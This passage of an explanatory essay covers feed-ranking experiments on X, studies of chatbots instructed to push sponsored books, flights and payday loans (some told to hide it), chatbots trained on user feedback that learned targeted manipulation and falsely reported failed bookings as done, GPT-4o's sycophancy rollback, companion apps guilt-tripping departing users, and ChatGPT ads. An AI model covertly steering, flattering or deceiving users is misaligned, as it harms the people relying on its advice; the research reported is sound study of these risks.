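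About three-quarters of participants had used the ranked feed before, and the rest had used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore test two changes separately: turning the algorithm on for people who weren't using it, and turning it off for people who were. The table shows the effect of each in percentage points:

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
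| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The group that had it turned off was about three times as large, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the difference. Turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or affective polarisation.

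Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow are part of the explanation. The ranked feed showed more conservative posts, more posts by political activists, and far fewer from news organisations. Some people who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Among participants whose feeds the researchers could record, those who had switched to the ranked feed ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their *chronological* feeds than those who had never switched. People would still follow those accounts after turning the algorithm off, which could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect.

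The other possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may respond to it differently. The political effects seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

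X's ranking has apparently kept its political slant. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared the same two feeds and found that right-leaning content was 22% more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning users and 25% more common for right-leaning users. The ranked feed did not boost left-leaning content for either group, and it showed right-leaning users 17% less of it. Toxic content was 80% more common in the ranked feed for left-leaning users, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning users. The audit measured only what the feed showed, not how it affected users.

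Neither study can show whether X favours conservative posts on purpose or because they attract more engagement. Gauthier and colleagues note that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

### Why the results differ

Differences in study design make some of these results easier to reconcile. A chronological feed changes many things at once. In 2020, it showed Facebook users less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts, which made an effect on hostility easier to detect. The choice of outcome also matters, because seven weeks on X could change someone's opinion of a new criminal investigation without changing a lifelong party loyalty.

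All the experiments also leave out the effects that changing a feed has on other people and, through them, on the user. In 2020, the friends of people with a chronological feed still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and passed on. Politicians, journalists and other heavy posters had no reason to change their style for a few thousand study participants. If a platform demoted outrage for everyone, these posters might write less of it. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to work better across a whole platform for this reason, and because their browser extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. This is plausible, but their experiment couldn't test it.

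A small average effect can be large in total. If 100 million people each spent 19 more seconds a day on a service, it would gain more than 500,000 hours of attention a day. The effect can also differ greatly between people. An average change of 1.5 points could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in ten moved by 15 points and the rest not at all. The second case would be more worrying if those few people were already close to extremism.

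### Weak influence or slow influence?

There is a good case that critics overstate the political influence of feeds. The 2020 experiments greatly changed what people saw for up to three months but had no detectable effect on their politics. Stray and colleagues note that another experiment removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram and also found no effect on political attitudes. Most of what people see isn't political. According to Iyer, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election. People also seek out some of the worst content themselves. Milli and colleagues cite research finding that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations.

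The opposing case is that an experiment lasting weeks can't measure an influence that has built up over years. Most participants had used ranked feeds long before the experiments began, so much of the change may already have happened. Gauthier and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) adds evidence from a controlled experiment in which combining engagement-based ranking with personalisation polarised audiences and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content.

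The idea of slow change is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that an experiment was too short. But it implies that longer exposure should usually have larger effects, and there is little sign of that so far. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of about 2 points after one week, and Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 points after up to six months. The experiments used different rankings and slightly different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

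A feed's influence can also last without growing. A feed might change whom people follow in their first few months and make little difference after that. Experiments on established users would then find almost no effect, even if the feed had permanently changed their politics. To test this, researchers could randomly assign new users a ranked or a chronological feed from their first day and survey both groups for several years. A platform could run this experiment fairly easily, but outside researchers would have to find people who were about to join.

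## What changes when the system can hold a conversation?

A chatbot writes its own text instead of selecting from posts that other people have written, as a feed does. It can therefore describe the same product differently to each customer and answer their objections. Customers also tell it things that would have to be inferred from their clicks in a feed, such as their budget or what was wrong with their last pair of shoes.

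A chatbot may use this to steer people because a company has instructed it to, as with the vacuum cleaner. It may also have learned to do so in training, if flattery or pressure could increase its reward. Researchers have tested steering under instruction more directly, mostly with shopping.

### Choosing an e-book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. They expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models among the best available in early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2.

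The software picked a fifth of the books at random and treated them as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better, on average, than the others, and someone choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

The search page put sponsored books at the top. One version of the chatbot also showed them first, but described every book neutrally. In the other three versions, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to one of these, and in another they instructed the model to hide its attempts to persuade.

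| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with orders to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Conversation alone made little difference. The gap between the search page and the neutral chatbot was 4.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The five models did not differ significantly, so a shop that wanted this effect could probably get it from any of them.

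The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 points, which could also be due to chance. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes disclosure will protect customers. But some people may have read the label and decided that the book sounded good anyway, so the result doesn't show that people ignored the labels.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were sponsored. People who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did were right 80.1% of the time when they named the books it had favoured.

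The 35.1% for the labelled version is harder to interpret, because the labels had already told people which books were sponsored. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected a label on a book with bias in the chatbot's advice. If so, the measure underestimates how many knew that a book was sponsored, but it may accurately reflect how few saw the advice itself as a sales pitch.

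### Selling one book by neglecting the others

Salvi and colleagues then examined the conversations to see how the models did it. The models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books. They also more often related sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points) and mentioned their popularity (by 33 points). Plainly false claims were rare, with a difference of only 3 points between sponsored and other books.

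But the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were used on the books without a sponsor. The models added caveats to these books 55 points more often and gave them flat, brief descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. If a reader asks for a thriller, the chatbot could, without saying anything false, spend a paragraph on why the sponsored one suits them, then call a better one "a solid mystery, though some readers find it slow".

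These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in response to each reader. Readers who were already easy to persuade may have led the models to use more of those tactics.

When the researchers told the models to hide their intent, the models toned down its most visible signs. The difference in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, and personal appeals became half as common. The difference in caveats fell only from 55 points to 38. The hidden version was less persuasive than the open one, but it still raised the share of sponsored choices about 14 points above the neutral chatbot's, and fewer than one person in six noticed any bias. The hidden version comes closest to manipulation under the definitions that require covert steering.

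### Did the buyers regret it?

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book across the versions, with no significant differences. The researchers then revealed the purpose of the experiment and the sponsored titles, and let everyone choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions, by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot, and by 1.2 points with search, which could be chance.

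So if 35 people in 100 kept their book at first, about 30 still wanted it after learning that a chatbot had steered them. This is good evidence against the idea that the chatbots mostly talked people into books they didn't want. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots really convinced people.

Another explanation is that most people evidently had little desire for the book they had picked, and such choices are easy to redirect. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to their book. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest difference in how much people valued sponsored and other books.

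Persuasion shifted demand from some titles to others without making people want a book more. A publisher would pay for that shift, and a platform could charge for it, but readers as a group gained nothing from it.

The experiment left out some of a shopper's usual defences. The researchers asked people not to look the books up elsewhere, nobody was spending their own money, and each person shopped only once. People might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a pension, and they might learn to distrust a chatbot that had given them bad advice before. On the other hand, the experiment promoted books at random, while a real advertiser would promote each book to the readers most likely to want it, which should make persuasion easier.

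### Advisers with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied advice that would do more harm than a biased recommendation for a novel. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems to solve with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Some had to choose a product, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, and others had to decide how to handle an emotional difficulty, such as a conflict with a close friend.

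Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. In the shopping problems, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, an over-budget one with needless features, and one that was cheap at first but required a subscription. In the emotional problems, the harmful options included avoiding the issue and blaming oneself. People rated all four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

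One chatbot tried to give neutral help. Another had a secret goal, with 100 points for getting the person to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. The table shows how often people switched their preference:

| | Neutral | Secret goal | Secret goal and tactics |
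|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in the shopping problems, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the one that had a secret goal. That would reduce the difference from 33 points to about 27, which is still large. The neutral chatbot's results are also a warning, since more than a quarter of its shopping conversations ended in a switch to a harmful option even though nobody had told it to cause one.

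The list of tactics made no measurable difference to how often people switched. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough. But the chatbot without the list had each person's personality test results and instructions to work out their beliefs and vulnerabilities before replying. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4o was already persuasive enough that the list didn't help.

The tactics did make the chatbot's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the shopping problems, 28.9% of the people who talked to the chatbot with the list of tactics mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the chatbot with only the goal and none for the neutral one. Most people still found all three chatbots helpful.

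Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 study at Google DeepMind is much larger, with more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain and India. It also found that a model instructed to manipulate could change what people believed and did, but the amount of manipulation in its replies did not consistently predict its success. An auditor who only counted manipulative phrases could therefore misjudge how much influence a chatbot has.

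These studies have the same weakness as the e-book experiment, because the researchers chose the chatbot's goal. They show what a company could do with a chatbot, but they aren't evidence that any company does it.

### Asking for a table

Users can also give instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a short request from the user could cancel a sponsorship instruction from the company. It built on an earlier 2026 study by Addison Wu and colleagues, which found that most of 23 leading models would recommend a much more expensive flight if its airline was a sponsor.

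In the test, a model acts as the assistant for a travel-booking site that has a sponsorship agreement with certain airlines. A user wants to fly to Mumbai, and the model can recommend either a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500 to $700. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time overall. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, recommended it 53.0% of the time.

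Maier and colleagues then added one of four requests to the user's message:

| Request | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Compare all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

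The request for a table worked best, but it also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction did nearly as well without a table. The test therefore doesn't show that a table would help when price isn't what matters, as with novels. There is some reason to expect that it would, because the e-book chatbots relied heavily on saying little about the alternatives, and a table with the same columns for every option makes that harder. But a biased model could still choose columns that favour the option it is promoting, or leave out the best option.

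The test also involved no people, so it can't show how many customers would think of asking. Those who most need to ask may be the least likely to do so. For example, someone who needs money today may not stop to compare lenders. In another part of the study, the models had instructions to promote three sponsors, all payday lenders (companies that make short, very expensive loans), and the user described being in financial trouble. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the ten downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by searching for certain words, which could mistake a warning for a promotion, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this was rare.

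The site's owner could also reduce the bias, but not as much as the user could. When instructed to put the customer first, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time instead of 45%. When the user asked for a table, it never recommended that flight.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations also depended on the user's wealth. It recommended the expensive flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in about 90% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% made almost no difference. The model was apparently following the instruction to favour sponsors when the user seemed able to afford the extra cost, rather than maximising the site's earnings. This bias is milder, but a wealthy customer still pays twice as much for the same trip.

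### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter them. Ads appear below a reply and are clearly labelled. By default, ChatGPT does not have access to the ad below its reply.

This is a very different arrangement from the one in the e-book experiment. Salvi and colleagues, like Sabour and colleagues, tested models that were instructed to persuade, and OpenAI does not describe its product that way. The experiment's closest match is the neutral chatbot that listed sponsored books first, which did only slightly better than search. Even that version mixed the sponsored books into its recommendations, which OpenAI says it doesn't do.

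ChatGPT shows ads to users of its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. People on more expensive plans see none, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It does not allow ads near conversations about sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics, and it does not accept political ads.

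The system chooses an ad using the current conversation, the user's general location and language, the text of the ad, and advertisers' hints about which conversations their products might be relevant to. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's stored memories about the user and the user's reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers do not receive the conversations, only totals such as the number of views and clicks.

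In October 2026, two trade publications described how ChatGPT selects ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that a customised language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find possible ads. The language model then selects candidates, other checks remove unsuitable ones, and an auction determines which ad appears and its price. This is much like the retrieval and ranking of a feed, except that the main evidence about the user is something they have just written.

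OpenAI's goal for these ads has shifted quickly from views towards sales. At first, advertisers paid for every thousand times an ad appeared. In May, OpenAI introduced payment by the click, along with tools that report what people do on the advertiser's site afterwards (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used bids for clicks or outcomes, and ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

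In OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser chooses a conversion, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and sets a maximum bid for one. As in Meta's auction, the system uses its forecast of how likely a conversion is to calculate the bid for each ad space. The advertiser still pays for clicks or views, not for conversions. The advertiser version of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* has described the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price", which means that a more relevant ad can beat a higher bid and that the winner pays roughly what it needed to beat the runner-up.

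Advertisers who pay for views can also have the system count purchases by people who saw an ad but never clicked on it. OpenAI argues that customers often see an ad, think about it and come back later, which is surely true of some. But many people who ask ChatGPT to compare running shoes would have bought a pair without seeing an ad, and uplift models are meant to separate those purchases from the ones an ad caused.

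The promise about answers matters more than the details of the auction, because people rely on the answers. Outsiders can't check it by inspecting the system, but researchers could test it by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads. They could then check whether ChatGPT mentions companies more often or more favourably once those companies begin to advertise. If they found no difference, the promise would be much more credible.

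Keeping ads out of ChatGPT's answers doesn't stop the answers from affecting which ads appear. The system chooses ads using the conversation, which includes ChatGPT's replies. If a reply suggests that a tired user buy a better mattress, mattress ads become relevant. No advertiser has influenced the reply, but OpenAI earns more from replies that lead to products than from replies that lead to an earlier bedtime. OpenAI says that it puts trust and user experience before revenue and doesn't optimise for time spent. Keeping to that means never training the chatbot on any measure that rises with ad income.

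OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, describes a test of a product that is closer to the experiments. "Sponsored Agents" let people who click on an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Because people choose to start this conversation and should understand that they are talking to a seller, they may be more sceptical than the e-book readers, who thought they were getting help from a neutral assistant. But more than half of the readers who saw a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, so knowing about the sponsor may not be enough. An experiment could compare the two situations directly.

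### How a reward for approval can teach flattery

A chatbot can also learn to steer people without being told to. Companies usually train chatbots partly on human judgements. People rate or compare answers, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Some companies also use signals from ordinary users, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

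This rewards approval, which usually but not always goes with quality. A person who asks whether their business plan is good may prefer praise to a correct warning that it will fail. If enough people reward the praise, training makes it more common. This can happen even if the chatbot doesn't look ahead, because a single flattering reply can be rewarded on its own. Rewarding return visits as well would add the incentive to change users over a longer period.

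An invented example shows why a chatbot might learn to flatter only some users. Suppose 2% of users love extravagant flattery and the other 98% find it irritating:

| Strategy | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter nobody | 70% | 70% | 70.0% |
| Flatter everybody | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |
| Flatter only the 2% | 70% | 95% | 70.5% |

Flattering everybody is a bad strategy, but flattering only the users who like it scores half a point higher than honesty. Training will favour this selective flattery if something in the conversation reveals which users like it. The company would have trouble spotting the change, because the average would hardly move and 98% of users would get exactly the same answers as before.

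*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots trained on user feedback can learn to manipulate and deceive, at least with simulated users. The researchers trained small language models on feedback from other models that played the users. When these users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbots reliably learned it. In a setting where they gave emotional support, chatbots encouraged users to go back to harmful habits such as drug use. In another, where they helped to book travel, they told users that a booking had gone through when it had failed.

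When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everybody else. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding standard safety training, or by having another model filter out bad replies before the chatbot learned from them. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler.

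The study's models are now old and the researchers chose which users would reward manipulation, so it can't show how often manipulation happens in real products. It does show that a chatbot's good behaviour towards most users is weak evidence that it treats all of them well. A company that tests its chatbot with confident, healthy adults could miss the manipulation.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

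The best-known case in a real product came a few months later, in late April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company admitted that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

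OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It could not attribute the problem to the ratings alone, because it had made several changes at once and each had looked beneficial separately. But it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

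Before the launch, the new model did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Because the A/B tests measured whether users liked the model, they could not detect flattery that users enjoyed. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the model anyway.

Experimental evidence suggests that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated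 its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

A company that trained its chatbot on any of those last three measures would reinforce the behaviour that made people worse at settling their quarrels. This is a stronger case of harm than a biased book recommendation, and no advertiser need be involved. Users might also object less, since they enjoyed the conversation and left it believing they had been right.

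### Staying after saying goodbye

Companion apps offer an artificial friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay longer or subscribe. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. They had a language model chat with the companions and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all.

The companions responded to roughly four in ten goodbyes with emotional pressure. Some complained that the user was leaving already or suggested that they would suffer if left alone. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new photo, or role-played holding the user back. Some ignored the goodbye and carried on talking.

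The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative reply engaged with the chatbot up to 14 times as much as people who received an ordinary farewell. They stayed out of curiosity or to argue with a reply that had annoyed them, rather than for enjoyment. An engagement figure would count them all as more active users.

These replies don't fit neatly into definitions of manipulation that depend on secrecy, because people can see the guilt-inducing message and many recognised it as manipulative. They fit better under definitions based on the method used, because making someone feel guilty towards a piece of software doesn't give them a reason to stay.

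The study can't show whether the companies planned these tactics. A developer may have written them into a character's instructions, the training may have rewarded longer conversations, or the model may have copied clingy characters from fiction. One of the six apps, designed to support well-being, used none of the tactics, so a companion app can work without them.

These replies may not be good for business. People who received the more coercive or needy ones said they were more likely to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. A company would conclude that guilt works if it measured the length of each conversation, but it might conclude the opposite if it measured how many customers remained after a year.

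## How does the platforms' business model direct AI research?

A company that earns money from engagement or sales has a reason to pay for research that predicts and increases them. Meta's accounts indicate how strong that reason is. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Ads brought in $63.06 billion of this, according to MediaPost's *Meta Q3* (2026), or 97.6%. The share a year earlier was 97.7%, calculated from the amounts in PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025).

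### What a 1% gain is worth

A 1% gain in Meta's revenue is worth about $2.6 billion a year. If a team of 1,000 researchers and engineers costs $1 million per person per year, including computers, the total is $1 billion a year, which the team recovers by raising revenue about 0.4%. At a company with revenue of $100 million a year, a 1% gain brings in $1 million, enough to pay for one such person. The same percentage gain is worth thousands of times more to Meta, so a few very large companies can afford research that nobody else would find worthwhile.

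Ad revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad, and research can raise either. A feed that keeps people scrolling has room for more ads, and better forecasts of user behaviour make each ad more valuable to advertisers. In the third quarter, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each on average, according to Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews. Together, these increases raised ad revenue by about 25%. Research can't account for all of that growth, because Meta also had 3% more daily users, and prices rise when more advertisers compete for the same space.

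Meta reported conversion gains of 3% to 5% for its advertising model GEM, far more than the 0.4% that the imaginary team needs, but more conversions don't automatically mean more revenue. An advertiser with a fixed monthly budget pays Meta the same amount and gets more sales for it. Meta benefits when that advertiser decides to spend more, which is likely but may take a while.

Ads now pay for much more than research on ads. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. That is more than half of revenue, and Meta's free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was −$2.1 billion. A week before the results, Meta released Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, describes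 the ad business as growing fast enough to support one of the technology industry's largest infrastructure programmes.

### People, computers and data

A company influences research most directly by paying researchers' salaries, because it decides what its employees work on. MIT Sloan describes a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson that measured how far AI research had shifted from universities to industry. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Companies were also hiring AI professors away from universities at eight times the 2006 rate. Professors who leave also stop training students, some of whom would have worked on subjects that don't interest companies.

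Researchers who stay at universities are limited by computing power. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Its image-classification models in 2021 were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI that year, which Meta alone now spends on capital projects about every four days.

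There is some evidence that this changed what academics study. Many of the researchers Ahmed spoke to had abandoned lines of work because they felt unable to compete with industry, according to a Financial Times extract in beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*. They lacked the computers or the engineers. Their accounts come closer to showing an effect on research topics than any count of papers does, but they come from interviews and don't show what the researchers studied instead. The effect also has little to do with advertising, since a company that had made its fortune from software or oil could have outspent the universities just as easily.

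For research on behaviour, private data may matter even more than computers. A university can rent chips, but it can't rent the histories of thousands of past actions per user that Meta's advertising models learn from. Outsiders have had to use substitutes. Carroll and colleagues simulated their users, Dezfouli and colleagues paid people to choose between two squares, and Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users to let them record their timelines. These are sensible ways to study influence, but each limits what researchers can learn. Nobody outside a platform can easily study how five years of recommendations changed ten million people, and the platform employees who could study it have other work to do.

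### Tools, grants and permission to publish

Platforms also give away software and models. Academics widely use PyTorch, which Meta developed, and Google's TensorFlow to build neural networks. Meta has also released its Llama language models, and Binz and colleagues built Centaur, their model of human choices, on one of them. These tools save universities years of work. They also make some projects much easier than others, and a researcher with a deadline will usually pick a problem that the available software and models already handle well.

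Platforms sometimes also give researchers a problem to work on. When Facebook released its recommendation model DLRM, outsiders gained a more realistic system to study, and any speed-up they found could also save Facebook money. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, direct research in a similar way because they determine what counts as an improvement. Across 20 benchmarks, Ahmed and colleagues found that industry, alone or with a university, held the best result 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. But a company that holds the record on a translation test didn't necessarily choose the test, and a hospital can use PyTorch to read X-rays. Of the ways platforms influence research, sharing tools and problems probably has the widest reach and the weakest connection to selling ads.

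Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. In the last five of those years, 10% of papers acknowledged funding from a large technology company and 51% from a public or non-profit body. The rest named no funder. Companies also fund the conferences themselves, and Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* describes the conferences' dependence on this money as a separate risk.

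Companies don't seem to use research grants to get better recommenders. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 31% of the papers companies funded were about language and 27% about computer vision, while only 3% came from the two conferences on the web and information retrieval, which cover recommendation and search. Those conferences published about 5% of the papers in the collection, so they got less than their share. Companies may prefer to do this research themselves, because they have the data and can keep the work hidden from competitors. Or they may fund academics mainly to build good relations with people they hope to hire.

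Employees generally need their company's approval to publish. The best-known dispute over this began in December 2020, when the Google researcher Timnit Gebru said that the company had fired her over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias. Google disputed her account. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, cite the case when they warn that private interests can lead to the abandonment of critical research. One dispute is little evidence of how often companies hold papers back, and withheld papers are hard to count. A milder form of selection, in what published papers report, is easier to see. The company papers on reinforcement learning in feeds, for instance, report engagement but not whether users' tastes changed.

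Companies also judge whether research has succeeded by testing it on users. Zhai and colleagues, for example, showed that their new ranking model raised engagement among Meta's users. That is far more convincing than a better score on an old dataset, and a university can't match it. But a live test can only detect improvements in what it measures, and only while it runs. If a researcher invented a feed that people watched 2% less this month but were much happier with in a year, it would fail a three-week test. The researcher would then have a failed project instead of a paper, even if nobody had forbidden the idea. Some companies have changed the standard by adding surveys to their tests, as YouTube did with star ratings, but the company still decides what counts as success.

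### How much research has a company behind it?

Estimates range from 9% to 79%, largely because researchers count different things. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) gives the 79% figure, but it examined only highly cited papers and counted both authors and funding.

| Source | Papers | What counts as a tie | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences, 2022 | Funding from a large technology company, named in the acknowledgements | 9% |
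| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language processing, 2000–2024 | At least one author at a company | 27.65% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Leading AI conferences, 2020 | At least one author at a company | 38% |
| Birhane and colleagues | Highly cited machine learning papers, 2018–2019 | An author at a company or funding from one | 79% |

The 9% is a minimum, because authors don't always name their funders and a company's own staff have no grant to acknowledge. Gnewuch and Ruas also had to leave out NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, because their database didn't cover it. The 79% comes from a small sample of the most successful papers, which have closer ties to companies than ordinary papers do. Company papers receive about twice as many citations as others, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023). That could mean that companies influence what other researchers work on, or just that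 people with more computers and better data produce more useful results.

Company involvement grew quickly and then levelled off. At leading conferences, 22% of papers had an industry author in 2000 and 38% did in 2020. In Bosten and Kleinberg's collection of 58,687 language-processing papers, the share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Companies funded 4% of papers at the ten conferences in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that large companies may be publishing more through their own channels and no longer need conferences to be noticed.

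Only 1,574 of the 16,226 industry-affiliated papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's collection had no author from outside industry. About nine in ten were joint work, so commercial and academic research overlap considerably. An academic with a company co-author may get data and computing power that no grant would pay for, but may also avoid a subject that would embarrass the co-author's employer. Readers can't easily tell when these ties have influenced a paper. The main language-processing conferences did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, and Bosten and Kleinberg propose adding one to the submission form.

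A more basic problem is that all these figures count companies of every kind, not just platforms. Nvidia sells chips, Microsoft sells software and computing, and Amazon sells a wide range of goods and services. The figures show that industry has become a major part of AI research, but not how much of that research advertising pays for.

### What influential papers care about

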